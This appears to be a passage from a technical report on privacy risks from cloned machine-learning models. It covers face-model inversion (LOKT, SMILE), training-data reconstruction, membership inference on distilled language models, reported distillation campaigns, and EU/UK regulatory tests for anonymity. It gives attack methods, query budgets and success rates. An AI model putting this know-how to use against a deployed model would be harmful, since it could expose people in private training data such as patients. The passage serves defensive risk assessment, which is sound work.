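Inversion also works less well on a clone built for general use. Nguyen and colleagues inverted a clone from a standard label-only cloning method and succeeded for 67.13% of people, compared with 92.80% for a LOKT clone of the same design. A provider who tests inversion on a clone made for a fidelity test may therefore underestimate the risk. Another attack, InverseNet, uses inversion to improve the clone itself.

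The table below compares LOKT with a white-box inversion of the original model. Providers can run the white-box attack themselves because they have the parameters. Each figure is the percentage of reconstructions that the separate classifier accepted.

| Original's training data and design | Attacker's public photographs | White-box, on the original | LOKT, on clones | Direct label-only search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
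| CelebA, FaceNet64 | CelebA | 99.0 | 93.9 | 73.9 |
| CelebA, VGG16 | CelebA | 97.0 | 87.3 | 57.4 |
| CelebA, with BiDO defence | CelebA | 87.5 | 60.7 | 37.4 |
| CelebA, with MID defence | CelebA | – | 60.3 | 39.2 |
| CelebA, FaceNet64 | FFHQ | 95.0 | 62.1 | 43.0 |
| FaceScrub, FaceNet64 | FaceScrub | 92.5 | 58.6 | 40.2 |

BiDO and MID are training methods that limit how much a model's internal features or outputs reveal about its inputs. LOKT still succeeded for about 60% of people against models trained with either method. Nguyen and colleagues report that BiDO reduced the white-box attack's success rate by 9.57 points, apparently compared with the undefended VGG16 model. Compared with the same baseline, LOKT's success rate fell by 26.5 points. BiDO therefore hindered the attack through clones more than the white-box attack, but a 60% success rate is still too high for a provider to rely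 on BiDO as a defence.

The fifth row may be closer to practice because it uses FFHQ, a more varied set of faces from another source. With FFHQ, LOKT's success fell by about a third, while the white-box attack's fell by only 4 points.

Models that recognise many more people are harder to clone for this purpose. Li and colleagues generated 20,000 faces and sent them to a model that recognised 8,631 people. The model assigned no face to 65.9% of those people, and doubling the number of faces barely helped. Ordinary clones trained on up to 10,000 of the model's answers had very low accuracy, and inverting them gave extremely poor results.

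SMILE uses the clone only to find a good starting face, then finishes the search on the original. To build the clone, the attacker adapts the last layers of a pretrained face-recognition model using 2,500 queries. The attack then uses 1,000 more for each person, for a total of 3,500 queries for one person and 52,500 for fifty. The abstract reports better results than earlier query attacks with about 5% as many queries. SMILE needs the original's scores as well as its labels, so its query counts aren't directly comparable with LOKT's.

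### Whether the clone's confidence carries over

LOKT's clones train only on labels, not probabilities. Yet inversion searches for a face to which the clones give a very high probability, and this works only if the original would give it a high probability too. Nguyen and colleagues attribute the match between the clones' probabilities and the original's to the order in which networks learn. Some generated faces show a person's typical features clearly, and the original tends to be confident about these. Because networks fit simple patterns first, a clone also becomes confident about the clear faces before the others. Its confidence therefore comes to follow the original's, although no single label reveals how confident the original was.

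To test this, they took 500,000 generated faces from the clone's training data and another 500,000 that it hadn't trained on. Most faces that the clone gave a probability above 0.9 also got a high probability from the original, and few got a low one.

That is good evidence about faces the generator happens to produce. But inversion maximises the clone's score, so it tends to find faces on which the clone is overconfident. If 5% of the clone's high-scoring faces were mistakes, the search could end on one much more than 5% of the time.

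The results with FFHQ suggest that this matters. Nguyen and colleagues saw the same pattern of agreement, but the attack succeeded for 62% of people using the clones and 95% using the original. Some of that gap may instead arise because the white-box attack also used the original's parameters to train its generator. With an older inversion method on the CelebA photographs, the gap was 12 points (81.1% against 69.0%).

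If the explanation is right, the clone learns a person's typical look best and unusual photographs worst, which also limits what an attacker can reconstruct from it. Membership inference tends to work best on unusual records, so a good result against one attack shouldn't reassure a provider about the other.

### A likeness or a record

Attacks called inversion recover different things. GAMIN's digits are class averages. Each of LOKT's faces resembles one person, because each class is one person, but none is a copy of a training photograph. The kernel attack recovered actual records. For the hospital's model, rare procedures need the most care, because the typical patient of a class with only two or three records may closely resemble one of the real patients.

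Even the claim that a reconstruction resembles the right person depends on how researchers score it. The usual method, used in the table above, is to train a second classifier on the same private photographs and count a reconstruction as a success if that classifier identifies the right person. *Revisiting Model Inversion Evaluation* (Ho, Koh and colleagues, 2025), accepted for a 2026 conference, argues that this method inflates the results. The paper shares two authors with LOKT.

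Their objection starts from Type I adversarial examples, which are inputs that a model assigns to a class although a human can see they don't belong there. Inversion raises a model's score for a class until the model assigns the input to that class, which is also how one makes such an example. Adversarial examples often fool other models trained on similar data for the same task, and the second classifier is such a model.

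To measure the effect, Ho and colleagues collected reconstructions that didn't show the target person and gave them to second classifiers. For comparison, they paired ordinary photographs of other people with randomly chosen identities.

| Attack and private data | Second classifier | Failed reconstructions accepted | Photographs of other people accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPA, FaceScrub | InceptionV3 | 89.04% | 0.94% |
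| PPA, FaceScrub | MaxViT | 73.95% | 0.22% |
| PLGMI, CelebA | FaceNet112 | 97.55% | 0.00% |

These are shares of the failed reconstructions only. Suppose an attack produces 100 faces and 60 are true likenesses. If the classifier accepts all 60 plus 36 of the other 40, the reported success rate will be 96%.

The last row is relevant to LOKT, whose main experiment used PLGMI for the inversion, CelebA for the private data and a FaceNet classifier for the scoring. If LOKT's failed reconstructions passed the scoring classifier as often as those in the last row, its score of 93.93% would give almost no information about how many faces were real likenesses. Ho and colleagues attacked an original model, though, and a face optimised against clones might fool the scoring classifier less often. LOKT's other measure, the distance to the nearest private photograph, doesn't resolve this uncertainty, because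 it relies on the same classifier's features.

Nguyen and colleagues also showed people five photographs of a celebrity and asked which of two reconstructions looked more like them. Participants chose LOKT's reconstruction over the direct search's in 64.3% of 1,000 comparisons. This supports the ranking of the two attacks but doesn't show that either produces a good likeness.

Some of the accepted failures could be near misses rather than the adversarial examples Ho and colleagues propose. A failed reconstruction may still share the target's hair, age and face shape, while a random stranger usually won't. Either way, the score counts some faces that don't show the target as successes. Ho and colleagues suggest using a multimodal language model as the judge, because it wasn't trained on the same task. With that judge, they found high rates of false success across 27 combinations of attack,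 model and data.

A provider can run a check that outside researchers often can't. For each reconstruction, the provider can measure the distance to the nearest training record of the target class and to the nearest record of that class that the model didn't train on, using equally large sets of each. If the two distances are about the same, the attack has recovered the general look of the class but nothing specific to the training records.

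### From a clone to actual training points

Haim, Yehudai and colleagues (2022), in *Reconstructing Training Data from Trained Neural Networks*, recovered actual training images from a network's parameters. They relied on a theorem about certain two-class networks. If training continues long enough after the network has classified every record correctly, the weights $\theta$, up to their overall scale, approach a solution of

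$$\theta = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \lambda_i\, y_i\, \nabla_\theta \Phi(\theta; x_i), \qquad \lambda_i \ge 0.$$

Here $\Phi(\theta; x_i)$ is the network's output on training record $x_i$, and $y_i$ is the record's label, $+1$ or $-1$. The gradient $\nabla_\theta \Phi$ gives the change in the weights that would raise this output fastest. The trained weights are a weighted sum of contributions from the training records. Only records on the margin, which the network classifies correctly by the smallest amount, have a non-zero $\lambda_i$.

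The attacker starts with at least twice as many random images as the training set contained, then adjusts the images and the $\lambda_i$ until the sum reproduces the weights. Some images come to match training records, while others remain noise. In a test with 20 points in a plane, this method recovered all 20, while ordinary inversion found 7.

Haim and colleagues trained a small network on 500 CIFAR-10 photographs to separate animals from vehicles, and recovered dozens of the photographs with some noise. The network had about 4.07 million weights and the photographs had 1.54 million pixel values, so there were more equations (one per weight) than unknowns (one per pixel value). By the same count, a model trained on 10,000 hospital records with 6,170 features each would need more than 61.7 million weights for the equations to outnumber the unknowns.

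Other conditions favoured the attack. The researchers trained the network for a million passes over the data, starting with unusually small weights in its first layer. Far fewer passes worked about as well, but standard starting weights gave poorer images. Recovery was harder with more training records and with convolutional networks. The researchers also picked out the best matches by comparing about 100,000 candidate images with the real training set, which an attacker couldn't do.

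In an appendix, Haim and colleagues suggest combining this with cloning, by first extracting the model through queries and then reconstructing the training set from the copy. But the equation ties a network's weights to the records that network was trained on. An ordinary clone is trained on the original's answers to the attacker's queries, so the method would at best return those queries, even if the clone agreed with the original on every input.

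The attack needs the original model's weights. Jagielski and colleagues' extraction of two-layer networks from very precise outputs comes close to providing them, but the copy's neurons can still differ in order and scale. The order doesn't affect the attack. However, scaling up a neuron's incoming weights and scaling down its outgoing weights to compensate leaves the network's outputs unchanged but breaks the equation. The attacker would have to restore the scale first, which is possible in principle because each neuron's incoming and outgoing weights have equal norms at a solution.

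No published work seems to demonstrate the combined attack on a neural network. The kernel experiments are the closest. In the 2016 experiment, both steps happened at once because extracting the parameters also extracted the records.

The second step is uncertain even with perfect access to the weights. The true training set satisfies the equation, but other sets may too, as Haim and colleagues acknowledge. *No Prior, No Leakage* (2025) concludes that training data does not leak to an attacker who knows every weight but nothing about the data. An attacker on the hospital's model would know something about the data, such as which features are yes-or-no answers and which diagnoses occur together. *Data Reconstruction* (2026) still considers it an open question why solving the equation should recover the true records at all.

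## Clones of language models

Suppose the hospital also trains a language model on its old discharge letters and sells a service that drafts new ones. The service returns text instead of a procedure. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. It calculates a probability for every possible next token, but customers often see only the finished text.

An attacker usually clones a language model by fine-tuning a pretrained one (training it a little further) on prompts and the original's replies. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) describes the same procedure. Training on the replies alone is called hard distillation, while soft distillation uses the original model's probabilities for each token. Wang and Luan cite another approach, in which researchers recovered parts of large commercial models directly from the probabilities that the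 interface returned.

A clone can also reproduce text from the training data of the pretrained model it was built on, which is easy to mistake for the original's training data. If a clone of the hospital's model can complete a paragraph from a patient leaflet, the leaflet may have been online and in the pretrained model's training data. A tester should run the same test on the pretrained model before cloning, and count only what cloning added. Made-up records, known as canaries, are a stronger check. Wang and Luan mention audits that plant them to trace exposure. If a clone reproduced an invented patient from the hospital's letters, it could only have learned about that patient from the original's answers.

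### Attributes of texts the attacker already has

He, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Extracted BERT Model Leaks More Information than You Think!*, used clones to guess private attributes of people in the original models' training texts. BERT is an early language model that turns a text into a list of numbers, called a representation, from which a small extra layer can predict a label. The originals were BERT models that predicted the ratings of US customer reviews or the topics of news articles or blog posts. Each trained on half of its data set and returned probabilities.

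The attacker cloned each original by fine-tuning another copy of BERT. The queries came either from the other half of the data set or from a different source (Amazon reviews or news stories). The attacker then trained a small network on similar, labelled texts to predict an attribute of a text from the clone's representation of it. For reviews and blogs, the attributes were the author's gender and age. For news, the network predicted which of five frequently mentioned people appeared in the article. Finally, the attacker received the original's training texts and guessed their attributes.

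The paper reports privacy scores, which convert to the success rates below. The news column gives the F1 score, which combines precision and recall, and the other columns give accuracy. The attacker sent as many queries as the original model had training texts.

| Basis for the guess | News | Blogs | Reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always the most common value | 50.1% | 50.4% | 61.9% |
| BERT before any fine-tuning | 30.6% | 56.0% | 50.6% |
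| Clone, queries from the same data set | 84.3% | 65.6% | 63.8% |
| Clone, Amazon reviews as queries | 82.1% | 65.7% | 64.0% |
| Clone, news stories as queries | 84.2% | 66.1% | 63.1% |

On reviews, attacks using the clones beat always guessing the most common value by only one or two points, a less dramatic result than the one on news. When the original model was XLNet-base, which has a different design from the clone, the attack on reviews was right 61.9% of the time, the same as that baseline. He and colleagues nevertheless call the leak with mismatched designs severe.

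It is also doubtful that the information came from the original model. Unmodified BERT is a weak baseline, since it did worse than always guessing the most common value on two of the three data sets. Fine-tuning it on almost any related task might have made the attributes easier for a small network to extract. The quality of the clone also hardly mattered. One clone of the blog model got only 18% of topics right, yet its representations revealed attributes with 64.4% accuracy, compared with 65.6% for a clone that got 95.6% of topics right. If the clones had learned about the training texts from the original's answers, the less accurate clone should have revealed much less.

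The attack leaks attributes of people who wrote the original model's training texts or are named in them. But the attacker already has those texts and only fills in a missing detail. The study by He and colleagues didn't test the attack on texts outside the training set or on the original model, so its results don't show that training on a text exposed anyone. For the hospital, the equivalent would be guessing a patient's sex from a letter the attacker already holds.

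The phrase "more than you think" in the paper's title refers to the view that cloning only steals intellectual property. It is consistent with the rule that a clone can't reveal more about the training data than the answers contain. The attacker also has a pretrained model, the texts themselves and thousands of labelled examples, and the rule doesn't limit what those reveal.

### Membership in a teacher's private data

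*Membership and Memorization in LLM Knowledge Distillation* tests more directly for a leak from the teacher. It divides 11,000 training examples from Dolly, a public collection of instructions and responses, into a private half for the teacher and a public half for the student. The instructions cover seven kinds of task, including brainstorming, classification and summarising. The halves contain no duplicates and share few phrases. The paper then runs membership tests on the student to see whether they can distinguish 1,000 of the teacher's private examples from 1,000 that neither model trained on.

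The teachers were GPT-2 XL, OPT-2.7B and LLaMA2-7B, and the students were smaller models from the same families. Databricks employees wrote Dolly in 2023, after the release of GPT-2 and OPT, so those students couldn't have learned the private examples in pretraining. The paper compares six distillation methods:

| Method | Text used to train the student | How the student matches the teacher |
|---|---|---|
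| KD | Public examples | KL divergence |
| SeqKD | The teacher's replies to public prompts | KL divergence |
| ImitKD | The student's own replies | KL divergence |
| GKD | Public examples | A weighted mix of KL and reverse KL |
| MiniLLM | Public examples and the student's replies | Reverse KL |
| DistiLLM | The same, in changing proportions | A modified reverse KL |

SeqKD is the closest to cloning through a text interface, because the attacker needs only the teacher's replies. The other methods need the teacher's probabilities for text that the teacher didn't write.

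Every distillation method left some membership signal in the student. With one of the strongest of the seven attacks, the AUC ranged from 0.64 for GKD to 0.83 for ImitKD. The students' AUC was about 70% of the teachers', but this ratio overstates how much of the signal survives, because guessing already scores 0.5. The AUC was about 0.68 for the largest GPT-2 student and 0.98 for its teacher, so the student kept a little over a third of the teacher's margin over guessing.

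The protection looks much better at low false positive rates. Averaged over the seven attacks, the share of members found at a 1% false positive rate fell from 18% on the GPT-2 teacher to 1.6% on its students, and from 37% to 1.8% for OPT. Random guessing would find 1%. These averages include weak attacks and could hide a few badly exposed records, like those Jagielski and colleagues found in other kinds of model.

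Several choices changed the leak:

- **The teacher's own text.** On OPT students, SeqKD raised the share of members found at a 1% false positive rate by about two-thirds relative to the other methods. The paper's explanation is that a teacher's replies may repeat sentences it memorised, so the student trains on private text after all.
- **The loss function.** Ordinary KL leaked the most and reverse KL the least. Reverse KL lets a student ignore some of the possibilities that the teacher considers likely.
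- **The student's own replies.** Replacing all the public examples with text written by the student raised the AUC from 0.69 to 0.76 for GPT-2 and from 0.76 to 0.83 for OPT.
- **The student's size.** The smallest OPT student had an AUC 11% lower than the largest, but it also kept only 83% of the teacher's performance on the tasks, compared with 98%.

Membership was also easier to detect for some kinds of task than others. The AUC approached 0.90 for creative writing, general questions and brainstorming, but stayed below 0.60 for classification, summarising and questions about a supplied passage.

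Verbatim memorisation followed a different pattern, with classification and questions about a passage among the worst tasks. According to the paper's introduction, students memorise 11.35% of the samples that the teacher memorises. In the results section, 11.35% is the share of samples for which student and teacher reproduce the same number of tokens, out of a possible 32, so a sample can count without being reproduced in full. Some answers are also easy to predict from the prompt, especially when it contains the passage or lists the possible classes. The paper doesn't report how many tokens an undistilled student would have produced.

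### Memorised text

In *Memorization Dynamics in Knowledge Distillation for Language Models*, Borkar, Chadha and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a teacher model, Pythia 12B, on a million web texts and distilled it into a model with 1.4 billion parameters. For a better comparison, they also trained a second model of that size directly on the texts. They counted a text as memorised if a model, given the text's first 50 tokens, produced the next 50 exactly. They repeated the experiment with two other model families.

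| Share of texts memorised | Pythia | OLMo-2 | Qwen-3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher | 0.33% | 8.90% | 3.45% |
| Small model trained directly | 0.17% | 0.40% | 0.86% |
| Distilled student | 0.07% | 0.09% | 0.26% |

To isolate what came from the teacher, Borkar and colleagues looked at 1,955 texts that the Pythia teacher had memorised but the directly trained small model had not. The student reproduced 18 of them after soft distillation and 50 after hard distillation, although its overall memorisation rate was the same in both cases. The result for Qwen-3 is less reassuring, since 27% of the texts that the student memorised were ones that the teacher had also memorised but the directly trained model had not.

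The student's training drew on far more of the private data than most clones' training would. In soft distillation, the student trained on the probabilities that the teacher assigned to the teacher's own training texts. In hard distillation, the researchers prompted the teacher with the first 50 tokens of each of those texts. An outsider who queries the hospital's model wouldn't have the openings of the hospital's letters to use as prompts.

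For a provider, though, 50 may be too low a count for hard distillation. That student also memorised 673 texts that both the teacher and the directly trained model had memorised. The paper doesn't count these as inherited, because a small model can memorise them without a teacher. But this student never saw the real continuation of a text unless the teacher reproduced it, so it must have got the continuations from the teacher's replies or been able to predict them anyway. Testing the small model before distillation would have separated the two explanations.

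Another of their experiments comes closer to cloning. They removed the 706 texts that the student had memorised, then distilled the same teacher again on the rest. The teacher had trained on the removed texts and memorised most of them. The new student memorised four texts, none of them among the 706. If the researchers tested it on the removed texts too, as the paper's wording suggests, very little verbatim text passed through the teacher's answers about other texts. This is to be expected, because a membership signal can survive as a slight shift in many probabilities, but reproducing 50 tokens requires getting every one right.

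Temperature may also affect memorisation and membership leakage differently. In Borkar and colleagues' tests, a higher temperature reduced memorisation in the student, but Jagielski and colleagues had found that it made membership easier to detect. A provider who tests only for copied text could therefore miss a membership leak.

Some recent membership results concern the data used for distillation and reveal little about the original's training data. Lu and colleagues studied student models that learn from feedback on their own outputs from a teacher that can see a reference answer. Their attack reached an average AUC of 0.875 at detecting which records the teacher had received. In a cloning attack, the attacker would normally have chosen those records. *A Survey of On-Policy Distillation for Large Language Models* (2026) describes an attack that detects which prompts were used in such training.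 This attack needs the student's full token probabilities before and after distillation, as well as the teacher or a similar model, so querying the finished student isn't enough.

### Reported distillation of commercial models

In February 2026, three US companies reported that others were distilling their models without permission. Google said it had identified a campaign of more than 100,000 prompts, apparently meant to copy its Gemini model's reasoning in languages other than English. The Taipei Times (2026) described a memo to a congressional committee in which OpenAI accused the Chinese company DeepSeek of continuing to distil US models. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) gave the most detail, attributing over 16 million exchanges with its Claude models to three Chinese companies.

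Anthropic reported larger figures in September. ClawBeat's *Anthropic Says Seven China-Based AI Labs Ran Industrial-Scale Claude Distillation Attacks* (2026) summarises that report, which attributed 151 million exchanges to Alibaba alone.

| Company accused by Anthropic | Exchanges | Main targets |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading of answers |
| Moonshot AI | over 3.4 million | Reasoning, tool use, coding, computer vision |
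| MiniMax | over 13 million | Coding, tool use |
| Alibaba | 151 million | Step-by-step reasoning |

The same month, the US agencies NSA, CISA and FBI (2026) published a joint advisory accusing six Chinese companies of distillation, saying they had extracted billions of tokens from versions of Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok since at least late 2024. In October, Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) said early evidence suggested that new methods had cut the amount of data distillers collected by around 90 to 99%.

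These accounts describe companies copying what the models can do, but none reports anyone using the clones to infer the original's training data. That is weak evidence that nobody has tried, because a provider sees the queries but not how the clone is used afterwards. Google says that distillation doesn't typically put average users at risk, since it doesn't threaten the confidentiality of the service. That statement is about Gemini's users, whereas a membership attack would threaten the people whose data Google trained it on.

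ClawBeat mentions one privacy problem: some of the accused companies fed their own users' conversations into Claude. This exposed those users' data to Anthropic but involved no inference about Claude's training data.

Inferring an original model's training data from one of these clones would also be harder than in the experiments. According to the advisory, the companies drew on several US models, and the clones presumably learned from much of the same public web text as the originals. If a clone reproduced a passage that looked private, an investigator would have to work out whether it came from Claude, from another company's model or from the clone's own training data.

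## Turning attack results into a judgement of a provider's risk

Suppose an attack on a clone of the hospital's model flags 6% of the patients in the training set. The attack may have detected their membership, or the result may come from a flaw in the test. Even if the result is sound, the risk depends on which people outside the training set the attack would also flag and which patients make up the 6%.

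### Controls for a test on a clone

The provider should start by running the same attack on the original and the clone, with the same records and the same score. If the two runs use different scores, the comparison no longer isolates what cloning lost. Li and Zhang's comparison of clones with originals has this problem.

The next control is a clone of a model that never trained on the tested patients. The provider trains a second original model without them, keeps all other settings the same, clones it with the same queries and repeats the attack. None of the tested patients is a member of this model's training set, so everyone the attack flags is a false positive. If it flags 6% of them on the first clone and 4% on the second, membership accounts for only 2 percentage points. The other 4 points may come from patients whose records any competent model would predict well.

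Two training runs on the same data produce slightly different models, so comparing a single pair of models can give a misleading result. The provider can get a more reliable result by adapting the likelihood-ratio attack (LiRA). It trains many original models on random halves of the data and clones each one. For each patient, it then compares the clones of originals that were trained on the patient's record with the clones of originals that weren't.

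The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's privacy regulators, describes much the same comparison in its draft *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (2026). To test whether an inference relies on a person's data, an assessor can try to draw it from two versions of the output, one produced with that person's data and one without. If the inference works equally well from both, it comes from knowledge of the population at large.

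The EDPB counts everything known to relate to one person as a single record, so if a hospital file has five rows for a patient, one for each stay, the control has to leave out all five. If it leaves out only one, the other four can still leave a trace of the patient in the second clone, which makes the leak look smaller than it is.

Only someone who can retrain the original model can run this control. *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained On Your Data*, a 2024 paper by Zhang, Das and colleagues that the EDPB (2024) cites in its Opinion 28/2024, addresses this obstacle. An outsider can't observe how the model would have responded to a record if it hadn't been trained on it, and so can't measure the relevant false positive rate. The attribute guesses that He and colleagues made from cloned text classifiers also lacked such a control.

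The provider must also keep the queries used to build the clone out of the test. If they include the tested members, the attack will look far too strong, as it did in Agbaje and colleagues' experiments with students and teachers trained on the same graph. If they include the test's non-members instead, the attack will look too weak, and its AUC can fall below 0.5. Whether to exclude near-copies is harder to decide, because a real attacker may well hold records that resemble the patients', so the provider can report results with and without them.

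Members and non-members also need to come from the same population. Karmakar and Basu compared photographs with handwritten letters, and the pool in MExMI mixed two image collections. A hospital could make the same mistake less obviously by taking its members from 2019 to 2022 and its non-members from 2024, since a change in diagnosis codes alone might separate the two groups. Splitting the patients at random before training avoids the problem.

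As a check, the provider can train a classifier to tell members from non-members using the records alone. The classifier should do no better than guessing. If it reaches an AUC of 0.65, an AUC of 0.67 for an attack on the clone is almost no evidence that the attack detects membership.

With clean data, the results usually fit one of these patterns:

| Attack on the original | Attack on the clone | Attack on a clone of a model trained without the records | Likely reading |
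|---|---|---|---|
| Strong | Strong | Near guessing | The leak passes through the clone |
| Strong | Near guessing | Near guessing | The original leaks, but this clone or this attack doesn't reveal it |
| Near guessing | Strong | Near guessing | The direct attack was too weak to measure the original's leak |
| Strong | Strong | Strong | The attack detects something other than membership |

The second pattern is the easiest to misread, because it is good news about one clone only.

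### How many accusations would be right

A membership inference attack can be less reliable on an attacker's list of names than on an assessor's balanced test set, because a much smaller share of the list may be in the training set. Suppose the list has 10,000 people and 100 of them are in the training set. An attack with a true positive rate of 10% and a false positive rate of 1% correctly names 10 of the 100, but also names 99 of the other 9,900. Only about 9% of the people it names are in the training set. If a hospital trained the model on patients with HIV, the other 99 could be suspected of having HIV without any real evidence.

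At a false positive rate of 0.01%, the attacker would expect about one false accusation. If the attack still found ten members, 91% of its accusations would be right. The odds follow from a short formula:

$$\frac{\text{correct accusations}}{\text{false accusations}} = \frac{\text{members}}{\text{non-members}} \times \frac{\text{true positive rate}}{\text{false positive rate}}$$

A stricter threshold normally finds fewer members too, so the third row below is more realistic than the second.

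| Members among 10,000 candidates | True positive rate | False positive rate | Correct | False | Share correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10% | 1% | 10 | 99 | 9% |
| 100 | 10% | 0.01% | 10 | 1 | 91% |
| 100 | 2% | 0.01% | 2 | 1 | 67% |
| 5,000 | 10% | 1% | 500 | 50 | 91% |

The last row uses the same attack as the first, but with a better list. Someone who saw a neighbour at the clinic may already think there is about a 50% chance that the neighbour's record is in the data. For that person, a positive result from the weaker attack has about a 91% chance of being right. A provider therefore can't dismiss a leak by pointing to poor precision on a large list, because some attackers will start with a short one.

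A false positive rate of 0.01% is also hard to establish. If the provider tests 10,000 non-members and the attack flags none of them, the true rate could be as high as 0.03% at the usual 95% confidence level. Lowering that limit to 0.01% takes about 30,000 non-members with no false positives, and the provider must set the threshold beforehand on other records. Many hospitals don't have records from that many patients outside the training set. In that case, reporting the upper limit is more honest than reporting a rate of zero.

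### Patients whom the average hides

Suppose an attack on the clone always finds 20 of the hospital's 10,000 members and does no better than guessing on the rest. At a false positive rate of 0.1%, it flags those 20 and about ten other members, for a true positive rate of 0.3%. The AUC is about 0.501. An attacker who tests one of those 20 patients will get the right answer every time, even though both figures look harmless.

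Dodd, Shilov and colleagues (2025) report in *Estimating Model-Level Membership Inference Vulnerability Without Reference Models* that, on image classifiers, the records most exposed to LiRA tended to have a low loss on the target model but a high loss on models trained without them. Training had lowered their loss to the level of easy records, so a plain loss threshold can't tell the two apart.

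This pattern leaves a gap that the provider can measure with little compute. Some hard non-member records still have a very high loss, while training has lowered the loss of most equivalent member records. Dodd and colleagues use the share of non-members whose loss is higher than that of nearly every member to predict how many members LiRA would find at a false positive rate of 0.1%. Across ten image architectures and four data sets, the typical error was 3.6 percentage points. For GPT-2 language models, whose losses are spread more symmetrically, the AUC of the plain loss attack was a better predictor, with a typical error of 1.8 points.

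The method needs no extra models, so it suits a provider choosing between several versions of an original model. But an error of 3.6 percentage points is large if the true figure is 2%. The method also gives one number for the whole model and doesn't identify any patients. It estimates the leak from the original, so the provider still has to measure how much of that leak reaches a clone.

To find the exposed patients, the provider has to repeat the attack on many clones and count how often it is right about each person. Too few repetitions will produce false alarms. With ten clones and an attack that guesses at random, each patient has a 1 in 1,024 chance of ten correct guesses, so about ten of 10,000 patients will look completely exposed by luck. A provider who can't train as many models as Jagielski and colleagues did can use one set of clones to pick out suspicious records and a fresh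 set to measure how exposed those records are.

### What changes once a clone exists

The UK's privacy regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), suggests that providers watch for suspicious queries, investigate them and, if necessary, block the account. The ICO's *How should we assess security and data minimisation in AI?* also warns that a provider who hands over a whole model will find it harder to monitor. A clone puts the provider in a worse position, because the provider knows which clients it gave a model to and has contracts with them, but may not know that a clone exists. Blocking the account stops new queries but leaves the clone running, and the provider's logs won't show which patients the clone's owner targets.

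The ICO adds that a model offered only through an interface isn't open to white-box attacks, because users have no direct access to it. This applies to the original model but not to a clone, which the attacker can access directly.

Deletion has the same limit. If a patient asks the hospital to erase their data, the hospital can delete the record and retrain the original model without it, but this doesn't change a clone already built from the old model's answers. Retraining protects the patient against clones built later. It could even help an attacker who clones the model again, because the attacker would then have clones from before and after the deletion, a pair much like the provider's own control. Separating the patient's effect from other differences between the two training runs would be difficult, but less so if the patient's record was unusual.

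Removing someone's data from a trained model is an unsolved problem even without clones. In October 2026, the ICO announced that ten large AI developers had changed how they handle personal data or promised to. According to Heaton's *The ICO is asking how businesses control AI agents. Can you answer?* (2026), the regulator accepted that it was still unclear how people could have their details removed from a model already trained on them.

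Whoever holds a clone can also try membership attacks invented after it was made. These could still reveal that a patient was in the old training set, even after the hospital releases a new model. A provider who discovers a leak a year after launch can fix the original but can't recall the copies, so testing is most useful before the interface opens.

### When a regulator would treat the model as personal data

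The GDPR, the EU's data-protection law, doesn't apply to anonymous information, so a provider may want to argue that its trained model is anonymous. EDPB Opinion 28/2024 says that models trained on personal data are not always anonymous and that national regulators should decide case by case. A model counts as anonymous only if, for every person in the training data, there is an insignificant likelihood that someone could extract that person's data directly from the model or obtain it through queries, intentionally or not. Regulators should consider all the means anyone is reasonably likely to use, as well as unintended reuse or disclosure of the model.

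Because the standard applies "for any data subject", a provider cannot rely on averages in its defence. The hospital with 20 fully exposed patients would fail, at least if an attacker could realistically carry out the attack. The EDPB also says that passing a test is evidence of resistance only to the attacks it covered. Its examples include membership inference, model inversion and reconstruction, but not cloning by query. But the list is open-ended, and a clone seems close to the reuse and disclosure that regulators should consider. A provider who has tested only the original model would have little evidence to show regulators about the risk from a clone.

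Under the 2026 draft guidelines, an attack counts as successful only if the inference is specific and meaningful. A specific inference concerns one identifiable person. To be meaningful, it must also rely on the data in question, be liable to affect that person's rights and interests, and not be available from general knowledge. Membership inference can qualify, and the EDPB gives the example of working out from a supposedly anonymous data set that someone belongs to a rowing club. A reconstruction of the typical hip-replacement patient probably wouldn't qualify, because it describes a population, but a reconstruction might qualify if only one patient had the procedure.

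One success can be enough, but the attacker has to know which result to trust. In one of the EDPB's examples, somebody infers the salaries of a large organisation's staff, gets only one right with any confidence, and can't tell which. That technique doesn't count as effective. By the same reasoning, a list with 10 correct names and 99 false ones would be weaker evidence against the provider than a list with 10 correct names and one false one. The draft sets no numerical threshold, so it is hard to say where between these two cases a regulator would set the limit.

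Several arguments that a provider might use against the threat of cloning would carry little weight under the draft:

- **Nobody would bother.** The EDPB cautions against relying on an attacker's lack of motivation, which is hard to prove and can change.
- **The terms of service forbid it.** A contractual ban doesn't count as a legal prohibition and can only supplement technical measures.
- **It is illegal.** Regulators will normally assume that people obey the law, but evidence of earlier breaches in comparable situations can overturn that assumption. The reported distillation campaigns against commercial language models might serve as such evidence.
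- **The customer lacks the skills.** If the customer could easily hire someone to carry out the attack, it still counts.

The draft also allows the same data set to be personal data for one party and anonymous for another, as Sidley's *EDPB Publishes Draft Guidelines on Anonymisation* (2026) explains. A clone might therefore be anonymous for a competitor who only wants its predictions, but personal data for an insurer with a list of patients. If the competitor is reasonably likely to pass the clone to the insurer, it could become personal data for the competitor too.

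These rules could still change. The consultation on the draft ran until 30 October 2026, according to Inside Privacy's *EDPB publishes draft guidelines on anonymisation* (2026), and the final version will replace the 2014 guidance that Opinion 28/2024 relies on. Captain Compliance's *EDPB Draft Guidelines on Anonymization and AI Web Scraping Spotlight Re-Identification Risks* (2026) reports that EU institutions were also negotiating reforms during the consultation that could alter core concepts of the GDPR.

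### UK guidance and the US taxonomy

In Britain, the ICO judges how serious membership inference is by how much membership reveals, and gives dementia and HIV patients as examples of sensitive groups. If a model stores training records by design, as support vector machines do, the ICO treats handing over the model as a transfer of personal data. Tramèr and colleagues' kernel experiment shows why a provider shouldn't assume that an interface keeps those records private.

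The ICO uses "model inversion" more broadly than most research on clones. Its definition includes attacks in which someone who already knows something about a person in the training data infers more, such as a genetic marker. Wu, Cui and colleagues (2024), in *Inference Attacks in Machine Learning as a Service*, call this attribute inference and reserve "inversion" for reconstructing training data. They complain that the literature mixes up the names. A provider who tests only whether an attacker can reconstruct faces or typical patients could therefore miss an attack that the ICO's definition covers.

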